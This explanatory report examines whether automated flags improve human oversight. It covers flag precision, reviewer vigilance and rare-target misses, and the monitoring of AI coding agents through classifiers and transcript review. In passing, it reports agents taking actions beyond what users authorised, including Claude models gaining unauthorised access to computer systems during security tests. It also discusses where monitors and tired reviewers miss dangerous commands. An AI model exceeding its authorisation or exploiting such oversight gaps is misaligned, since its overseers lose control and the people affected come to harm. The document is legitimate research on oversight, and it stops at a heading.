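# Targeted human review: whether automated flags improve oversight, and what reviewers need to see with each flag

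## Flagged review and how its quality is measured

In targeted human review, an automated checker examines every case and flags a few, and people look only, or mainly, at those. The checker can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or a large AI model. A case is anything that might need a second look, such as a scan, a legal document or an action by an AI agent. Under blanket review, people look at every case.

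Coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a computer, work under both kinds of oversight. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks its user for permission before running commands or changing files. One person judges every request, which can mean hundreds of decisions a day, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. For agents working inside Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, other software filters and summarises those, and people read about 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, so people read about one in a million, or fewer.

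The user in manual mode has a few seconds to review each action. The people with 50 transcripts could spend an hour on each, but they know nothing about the rest. We can't tell from these figures whether the user or the transcript reviewers catch more real problems. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that the user is careless, since most prompts concern routine commands, and the 50 transcripts may not be the ones most worth reviewing.

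### Four arrangements that involve flags

Several different set-ups use flags, and it is easy to quote evidence about one of them in support of another.

In targeted review proper, people review only the flagged cases, and the rest go through. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents this way. Pistillo and colleagues infer from its disclosures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did) were sent for human review. Targeted review saves time, and OpenAI also argues, according to IT Brief UK, that it helps protect privacy by limiting human review to interactions that look problematic.

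Flags can instead only order the queue. The US medical regulator, the FDA (2020), has a device class for software that notifies clinicians when a time-sensitive scan is waiting. One such product, in a summary that Innolitics reproduces, helps radiologists prioritise suspicious screening mammograms within their normal worklist, but they still read the others. The expected benefit is speed, so the regulation's text in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* gives improved time to review as its example of triage effectiveness, alongside the accuracy of the algorithm. An ordered queue can become targeted review by accident if staff finish every day with the bottom of the list unread, because the order then determines which cases they review.

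Marking is different again because people still review everything, but with the checker's opinion in front of them. A spell-checker, for example, underlines words, and the writer still reads the whole page. A missing mark also gives the reviewer information. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a theoretical paper, concludes that a rational person should be readier to say "problem" when such a system raises an alert and less ready when it stays silent. Marking can therefore make reviewers more likely to miss problems in unmarked cases.

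Lastly, a checker can block actions without asking anyone, as Claude Code's auto mode does. A classifier examines the riskier actions before they run, and when it blocks one, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. The program asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Until then, a wrong flag makes the agent retry but takes none of the user's time. To test auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. This compares blanket review with no human review, so it is good evidence that blanket review can be very weak, but it doesn't show what people would do with the classifier's flags if they received them.

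Organisations can combine these approaches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending high-impact, irreversible or novel ones to people. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The classifier blocks a flagged action, ends the task and then alerts a person. In all of these set-ups, it also matters whether the reviewer's verdict can stop anything. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes advisory review, where a reviewer can record a rejection but the action can still run, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what can happen next.

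### The basic measures, on 10,000 cases

Suppose a queue has 10,000 cases and 100 of them are real problems. Its prevalence, the share of cases that are problems, is 1%. A checker goes through every case. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 problems, and its false-positive rate is 5%, meaning it also flags 5 of every 100 harmless cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
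| Problems | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The checker raises 575 flags, of which 80 are correct. Its precision is about 14%, which is also the prevalence of problems in the reviewer's queue. About six flags in seven are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, because harmless cases outnumber problems 99 to 1. Precision depends on how common problems are as well as on the checker. If only 10 of 10,000 cases were problems, the same checker would raise about 508 flags, of which 8 would be correct.

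Real checkers can do better than this one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an early version of its two-stage classifier. A fast filter instructed to err towards blocking runs first, then a slower model reasons about whatever the filter caught. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, the filter alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and both stages together had 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone past what the user authorised, the filter missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%. Applied to the 10,000-case example, the filter would produce about 935 flags, 93 of them real problems. The full pipeline would produce about 123 flags, 83 of them real problems, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct, but it would miss ten more problems than the filter alone.

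The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### Two meanings of signal-to-noise

The claim that flagging improves the signal-to-noise ratio can mean two things, and only one of them follows from the arithmetic.

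It can mean the ratio of problems to harmless cases in the reviewer's queue. In the example, this ratio goes from 1:99 to 80:495, or about 1:6. That is a 16-fold improvement, which equals the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (80% over 5%) and doesn't depend on the starting ratio. Any checker that flags problems at a higher rate than harmless cases improves this ratio.

It can also mean how different problems and harmless cases look to the person judging them. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI, splits a reviewer's performance into two parts. Imagine that every case leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions from harmless cases scatter around one average, and those from problems around a higher one. Discriminability,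 written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts saying "problem". Researchers cannot observe impressions, but they can work out d′ from two rates that they can count:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

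H is the share of problems the reviewer catches, and F is the share of harmless cases the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64).

A reviewer who catches 80% of problems and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless cases has a d′ of about 2.5. So does a colleague who catches 95% and wrongly rejects 20%. They are equally good at telling the cases apart, but the colleague needs less evidence before he objects. On a test set that is half problems and half harmless cases, both would be right 87.5% of the time, so an accuracy score would not show that they make very different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that in studies of AI assistance, a tool can shift the user's evidence threshold while measured performance stays the same.

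Flagging gives a reviewer good reason to lower the criterion, which is the strength of evidence they demand before rejecting a case. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard result that this criterion should be proportional to the odds that the case is harmless, multiplied by a term for the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the example, those odds fall from 99 to about 6. A reviewer who lowers the criterion accordingly will catch a larger share of the problems in the queue and reject more of the harmless cases, without getting any better at telling them apart. An experiment that finds people catch more problems with flags therefore also needs to report false alarms to show whether their judgment improved.

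Whether d′ itself goes up is much less certain. It could rise because the reviewer can spend about 17 times as long on each of 575 cases as on each of 10,000. But it could also fall, because the 495 harmless cases in the queue are the ones the checker flagged by mistake. If the reviewer relies on the same signs as the checker, those cases will look like problems to the reviewer too, and the easy harmless cases are no longer in the queue.

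### The quality of the whole system

In targeted review, a problem is acted on only if the checker flags it and the reviewer then agrees. The system's sensitivity is therefore the checker's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewer's sensitivity on flagged cases. If the reviewer in the example recognises 90% of the 80 flagged problems, the system catches 72 of the 100, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above 80.

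Human reviewers can miss a problem even after a monitor has flagged it. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments (the practice tasks on which the company trains its models), but that in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company has not said how often this happened. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind the monitors at Anthropic or OpenAI, although outside testers have attacked automated checkers at both companies. They propose testing monitors and reviewers together by planting known flaws across all agent activity and counting how many go uncaught. Planting flaws only among the flagged cases would test only the reviewers.

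The multiplication is exact only if the reviewer's catch rate was measured on flagged cases. A catch rate from some other set of problems may mislead, because people and checkers can find the same things hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general formula for AI systems that write code and the systems that check it. The rate at which flaws escape equals the product of the two average failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same inputs. The same formula applies to marking, where people read everything and a problem escapes only if checker and reader both miss it. If one misses 20% and the other 50%, multiplying gives 10%, but the true escape rate is higher if they tend to miss the same problems. In targeted review, this overlap raises the reviewer's catch rate because the flagged problems are the easier ones, while the 20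 unflagged problems are ones that people would also have struggled to see.

Sensitivity should be reported alongside the number of harmless cases rejected and the time review takes. If the reviewer wrongly upholds a tenth of the 495 false flags, about 50 harmless cases get rejected, which delays treatment or blocks work. Review also takes up staff time and delays the response. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the wait for a flag, the wait for a reviewer and the wait for a remedy. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run ended only after two and a half hours. A faster reviewer would not have shortened that delay much.

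A plain count also ignores severity. When Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions, it used a scale from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (such as deleting rows from a production database) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). A checker that catches 80 overwritten scratch files but misses 20 deletions from production databases still has a sensitivity of 80%.

### The argument for targeting

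The case for targeted over blanket review rests on four premises:

1. Review of everything, in the time available, catches little.
2. The flags contain most of the problems that matter.
3. Reviewers use the extra time well.
4. The loss among unflagged cases is smaller than the gain among flagged ones, and it is possible to measure that loss.

The words "in the time available" are important because the premise concerns the review that people actually do, at the volume they face. A fresh expert with unlimited time can find things that a classifier overlooks, and Anthropic concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The premise can hold for a developer clicking through prompts in the middle of a project but fail for a radiologist whose whole job is reading scans.

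The loss in the last premise is also smaller than 20 problems, because targeting gives up only the unflagged problems that blanket review would have found. If blanket review catches a fifth of all problems, it finds about 4 of the 20 unflagged ones and 16 of the 80 flagged ones. Targeted review misses those 4, but a reviewer who recognises 90% of flagged problems finds 72 of the 80 instead of 16. But if blanket review already catches 85% of all problems, switching to targeted review with the same checker and reviewer loses 17 unflagged problems and gains 4 flagged ones.

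The people running such a system don't see this table. They know there were 575 flags, and after review they can estimate how many were right. The 20 missed problems are among the 9,425 cases that no one has opened, about one in 470, so a small random sample of those cases would most likely contain none.

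## Why reviewing everything becomes superficial

The argument for targeted review assumes that people who must review everything in the time they have catch few of the problems. Experiments going back to the 1940s give two reasons to expect this. People detect less the longer they keep watch, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. But participants in those experiments watched dials or searched pictures, which may not be much like reviewing an agent's commands.

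### Keeping watch for a long time

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes his 1948 findings. In his Clock Test, which imitated a radar display, a pointer moved in steady single steps and participants had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement, and the drop was often complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

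Mackworth also looked for ways to restore attention. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since his first experiments, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect. If a company's users approve things carelessly, telling them to read more carefully is therefore unlikely to do much.

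The decline is fairly moderate, though. In the curves the review reproduces from three laboratories, detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two. If reviewers catch only a small fraction of problems, something besides the length of the watch must be responsible.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that participants adopt a stricter criterion over time and so report fewer doubtful signals. That year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell, meaning that participants got worse at telling signals from everything else. People may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two changes.

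These tasks also differ from most review work in how long the target stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the double step is over in a moment, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist chooses to move on. A permission prompt also stays open until someone answers it, so nobody misses a dangerous command because they looked away for a second.

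### Looking for something rare

Experiments on visual search come closer to review. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search pictures that somewhat resembled airport X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers explained this low-prevalence effect by suggesting that people give up each search sooner after a long run of empty pictures. Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* tested a simpler explanation, that people often see the target but have already pressed the "no" key.

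In one experiment, 20 young adults searched for a tool among other objects over 1,400 trials, with a tool in 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures. The ten who could not change an answer missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as tools became rarer. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. The differences between the second group's miss rates were small enough to be due to chance, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

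A field test suggests that hasty key presses, which an undo button could fix, don't fully explain why people miss rare targets. It involved radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per picture. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because a false alarm in the session didn't send a healthy woman for more tests. Even in the clinic, they found 70% of the cancers, so rarity had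 made blanket review worse but not superficial.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, which makes misses more likely, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) barely changed. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

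The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which is a common sign of publication bias. The effect was also larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right, which kept reminding them that there was usually nothing to find. People who approve an agent's commands rarely get such feedback, so rarity may affect them less than these experiments suggest.

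However, most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and real problems can be far rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to recognise. Still, the result suggests that reviewers who are good at spotting familiar problems can be poor at spotting a kind they have rarely seen.

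The effect has proved hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only adding short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people screen. More recently, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reported some success with the two methods in its title, but an employer would find it hard to keep giving staff false feedback for long.

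Making people answer more slowly did not help, which weakens the case for targeted review, since it is supposed to work by giving people more time per case. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that participants may have spent the delay waiting before they began searching. If so, extra time might still help people who spend it on the case.

### One dangerous command per session

Users of coding agents work through long sessions in which dangers are rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic measured this in a study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026.

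The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. The dangerous command that replaced one prompt in each session never actually ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with what auto mode's classifier did on the same commands. The company gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

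| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier let it through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. The testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Having the testers review everything that the classifier allowed would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

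The testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Either way, breaks and shorter sessions would not have made this good review, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

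The study had no group that reviewed only flagged prompts. Its testers also weren't protecting their own projects, and a developer who could lose a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 89% could depend heavily on which ones it chose. The company was also testing its own product, just before making it the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

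A more technical problem is that the study doesn't compare false alarms. Anthropic has published a false-positive rate for an early version of the classifier on other data, but not how often these testers refused harmless prompts. Without that number, we can't tell whether the testers were inattentive or just very reluctant to object. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse permission prompts in general. Their sensitivity (d′) would then be poor, at about 0.8. If they refused only 2 in 10,000, the same 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands would mean a good d′ of about 2.4 and an extreme reluctance to object. Inattentive reviewers and reluctant ones would need different remedies, although both let most of the dangerous commands through.

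Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm (7 or more on the company's ten-point scale) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they gave the agent. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flagged more auto mode sessions over trivial matters, the share with severe harm would fall without anybody being safer. The result fits with the controlled study, but it is much weaker evidence.

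Asking people to review everything can lead them to stop reviewing altogether, and many users have stopped reviewing commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Commands and plans

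Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

People may give each decision more thought when they face fewer of them and have enough context to judge each one. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and how, while a single command can be hard to assess without knowing what led up to it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the related changes together.

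But users may simply have more reasons to object to plans. A user can reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or because they have a better idea, and little work is wasted if the agent hasn't started. Hardly anyone has a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder. The 39% therefore shows that users engage with plans, but not that they would notice something dangerous in one. To settle the question, someone would have to plant similar dangers in plans and commands and count how many people catch in each. Anthropic's study did this only for commands.

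Even a reviewer who reads a plan carefully hasn't checked what the agent does afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. A sensible plan to clean up old files can still go wrong if one of the fifty commands that carry it out deletes the wrong folder.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

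Review can also fail when problems are common and people have time to look for them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect, which the study's automatic checks didn't detect, in another two. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the error. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

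They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often too generic to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and then an equal refund would, because the total should come to zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't understand what it meant. Skill seemed to matter, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven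 advanced programmers and six beginners.

Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so the rarity of defects can't explain these misses. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but part of the difference may be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. More time also helps little if reviewers don't know what to test.

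Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they couldn't move on until the checks passed, and the comment described what was wrong. Real flags are often mistaken, and reviewers can usually dismiss them, so this result is limited evidence that flags help.

When the task right after a visible failure contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and overall participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). So a visible failure may not have made participants more careful, but if it did, a single task with correct code was enough to make them relax again.

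### When quick approval is reasonable

A user who approves nearly everything may be acting sensibly. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds. Even a user who caught every dangerous prompt would spend about 83 hours reading for each one. If the damage from a dangerous prompt typically takes an afternoon to repair, the user is right to approve prompts without reading them properly.

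Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and several said they deliberately check less when the stakes are low or when the system has been doing well. *Vigilance and Target Detection* similarly suggests that part of the vigilance decrement comes from participants learning how rare the signals really are and adjusting to that.

This is a fair defence of the reviewer, but not of blanket review. If it is rational to barely look at the prompts, they provide very little protection, which is the premise. The calculation also changes when a mistake could wipe out a production database, because 83 hours of reading might then be worthwhile. But users have to notice when the stakes rise and then start checking properly. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will, since people often felt sure of code they hadn't tested properly. One interviewee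 admitted that when he was very busy, he might not even realise he was doing it mindlessly.

Mitchell and colleagues expect oversight of agents to get worse over time, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a multi-step plan is already under way. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users reward output that is easy to skim. So far there is much less evidence for these long-term effects than for fatigue within a session. The paper relies partly on self-reports and on a study of people writing essays with AI, and neither measures how well someone supervises an agent after a year.

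Few people now propose that humans should approve every action indefinitely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, and recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, based on how risky and reversible the action is. Even with auto mode available, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

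## When a fixed amount of attention is better spent on flagged cases

With a fixed number of staff hours, targeted review catches more problems than reviewing every case only if the extra time per case raises the reviewers' catch rate enough to make up for the problems the checker fails to flag.

### The break-even condition

Let d(t) be the chance that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a problem case catches it. A team with T minutes for N cases has T/N minutes per case under blanket review, so it catches a share d(T/N) of the problems. Under targeted review, the team divides the same T minutes among the F flagged cases. Those contain only a share s of the problems, where s is the checker's sensitivity, and the reviewers catch d(T/F) of them. Targeting catches more problems when

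$$s \times d(T/F) > d(T/N)$$

In Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's field test, radiologists found 70% of cancers in the clinic and 88% when cancers were common. If flags raised the clinic rate to 88%, the checker would still need a sensitivity of about 80% (0.70/0.88) for reviewing only flagged cases to match blanket review. By contrast, in Anthropic's coding study the rates were 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the classifier, so people who reviewed only the blocked commands would need to stop just over 15% of them to match blanket review. The testers stopped nearly 15% without knowing which ones the classifier had blocked, so almost any benefit from the extra time would have been enough.

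The condition doesn't account for harmless cases that reviewers wrongly reject. If reviewers reject the same share of the harmless cases they see with or without targeting, targeting leads to far fewer wrongful rejections, because reviewers see far fewer harmless cases.

### Three budgets for the same 10,000 cases

In the example of 10,000 cases with 100 problems, the checker raises 575 flags and 80 of them are correct. To compare the two arrangements, we need a curve for d(t):

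$$d(t) = 0.95\,(1 - e^{-t/4})$$

On this invented curve, a reviewer catches 21% of problems after one minute, 60% after four and 87% after ten, but never more than 95%.

| Staff time | Minutes per case, blanket | Problems caught, blanket | Minutes per case, targeted | Problems caught, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.6 | 13 | 10.4 | 70 |
| 1,000 hours | 6 | 74 | 104 | 76 |
| 2,000 hours | 12 | 90 | 209 | 76 |

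With 100 hours, targeting has such a large advantage that a much worse checker would still match blanket review. A sensitivity of only 15% would be enough if the checker raised as many flags. But it would have to be better than chance. Flagging 575 cases at random would pass on about 6 problems, and the reviewers would catch 5 of them, compared with 13 under blanket review.

The two arrangements catch the same number of problems at about 1,070 hours, or 6.4 minutes per case under blanket review. By then, reviewers of flagged cases have nearly two hours per case, but they can't catch more than 95% of the 80 problems in those cases, which is 76. Blanket review isn't limited to 76, so it keeps improving with more time.

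The 6.4-minute break-even point depends on the curve, and would fall to 1.6 minutes if people could judge a case four times as fast. The better arrangement also depends on how the available hours compare with the number of cases, which can grow quickly when AI agents produce them. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours to review 10,000 agent actions. That is 6 minutes per action, close to the break-even point, so the company has little reason to prefer either arrangement. If its agents then produce ten times as many actions of the same kind, the same staff would catch 13% of the problems with blanket review and 70% with targeted review. Jarmak warns that blanket review can still appear to give every case equal scrutiny while each case gets less of it.

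### How much an extra minute helps

Reviewing every case can be better than reviewing only flagged ones because the first minutes on a new case are more useful than the hundredth minute on a case already under review. If every minute were equally useful, targeted review would be better whenever problems were more common among flagged cases than in the whole queue.

Colonoscopy provides some data on this. A doctor inspects the lining of the colon while withdrawing a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, analysed 31,780 examinations. When they compared examinations by length, the gain in adenoma detection from one more minute rose from 1.5 percentage points at four minutes to 3.9 at about eight, then fell to 1.2 at fifteen. But the recorded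 time includes removing whatever the doctor finds, so finding an adenoma also lengthens the examination.

To get around this, they measured each doctor's usual pace using only examinations where the doctor found no polyp and took no tissue. The fastest quarter of doctors averaged 3.6 minutes and found adenomas in 14% of all their patients. The next three groups averaged 5.6, 6.9 and 8.6 minutes and found adenomas in 21%, 23% and 22%. Extra time seems to bring diminishing returns, although slower doctors may also be more skilled or more careful. Detection rose less with time among radiologists reading CT scans of the colon. They took about half an hour on a scan they judged normal, and *Computed tomographic colonography* estimates that 16% more reading time was associated with only 1% more detection.

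These studies compare people who chose their own pace. Managers can give reviewers ten minutes per case but can't ensure they spend it looking. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) followed 42 doctors whose hospital asked them to take at least seven minutes. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100% over 23,910 colonoscopies, but the doctors didn't find more polyps. Some may have withdrawn the camera more slowly without looking more carefully, or most may already have been near the point where extra time stops helping. Required time did help in a randomised trial that Khader and colleagues cite, where doctors found adenomas in 36.6% of patients when they took nine minutes and 27.1% when they took six.

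When the budget is small, targeted review can catch more problems than blanket review even if reviewers waste much of their time. With 100 hours, reviewers of flagged cases have 10.4 minutes for each. If they used only two of those minutes properly, they would still catch 30 problems, compared with 13 for blanket reviewers who used all of their 36 seconds per case. The two groups would catch the same number only if the targeted reviewers' attention fell to about 46 seconds per case.

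### Cases that take time to understand

On the invented curve, even a ten-second glance has some chance of catching a problem, which is optimistic. To judge a command in the middle of an agent's session, a reviewer may first have to read what the user asked for and what the agent has already done. Suppose this reading takes two minutes and the reviewer can't catch anything until it's finished, so the curve starts after that.

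With 100 hours, blanket review now catches no problems because reviewers have only 36 seconds for each case, while targeted review still catches 67. With 1,000 hours, blanket review catches 60 and targeted review catches 76. The two methods catch the same number at about 1,400 hours.

However, a sensible team without a checker wouldn't spend 36 seconds on every case. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) studied an operator who watches camera feeds and whose chance of a correct decision stays low until a critical time, then climbs and levels off. They proved that if the cases are identical and the total time is fixed, the operator should pick a certain number of cases, divide the time equally among them and drop the rest. If each second spent on a case instead helps less than the one before, right from the start, every case should get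 equal time.

By the same reasoning, the team with 100 hours and no checker should choose about 1,100 cases at random and read each for 5.4 minutes. It would catch about 6 problems instead of none. Leaving most cases unread can therefore be right even when nobody knows which are suspicious, although a checker makes this approach far more productive.

All of this assumes that cases can wait. Srivastava and colleagues also analysed queues in which cases lose value over time, and found that the operator should sometimes skip a case so that the others don't have to wait. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) deals with a similar problem on social media, where sending more posts to people reduces the harm from unreviewed posts but lengthens the queue. A harmful post that a moderator removes after a week has already done most of its damage, so a plan that catches the most problems may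 not prevent the most harm if it catches them late.

### If the missed problems are worse or harder to see

Counting problems treats them all as equally serious, but each of the 20 unflagged problems could do more harm than a flagged one. For blanket review to prevent more harm than targeted review with 100 hours, each unflagged problem would have to be about 23 times as harmful as a flagged one. That threshold falls to 3.6 times with 500 hours and 1.15 times with 1,000 hours.

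A factor of 23 is plausible, given how widely the harm from agents' mistakes varies. To allow for this, s in the break-even condition should be the share of total harm in the flagged cases. A checker that flags 80% of the problems but misses the most serious ones might cover only 15% of the harm. Even so, 100 hours of blanket review would still miss 87% of the most serious problems, so the team would do better to improve the checker or find more hours than to switch to blanket review.

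The calculation also assumes that flagged and unflagged problems are equally easy for people to spot. If they aren't, the condition needs a separate curve for each:

$$s\,[d_f(T/F) - d_f(T/N)] > (1 - s)\,d_u(T/N)$$

Here d_f is the reviewer's curve for problems the checker flags, and d_u is the curve for problems it misses. The left side is what targeting gains among the flagged problems, and the right side is what it loses among the missed ones.

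In Anthropic's study, people were only about a third as likely to stop a command the classifier missed as one it caught. If the same ratio applied here, blanket review with 2,000 hours would find about 6 of the 20 unflagged problems instead of 18, and its lead over targeting would shrink from 14 problems to 3. But the ratio is based on only six commands, and the people in the study clicked through prompts rather than studying each one for twelve minutes. With more time, they might catch problems that a classifier can't recognise, such as a command that looks normal but contradicts something a colleague said in a meeting. Then d_u could be higher than d_f, and blanket review would look better than in the table.

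People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reviewers may also catch more per minute in the flagged queue than in the full one.

### Reviewers who tire

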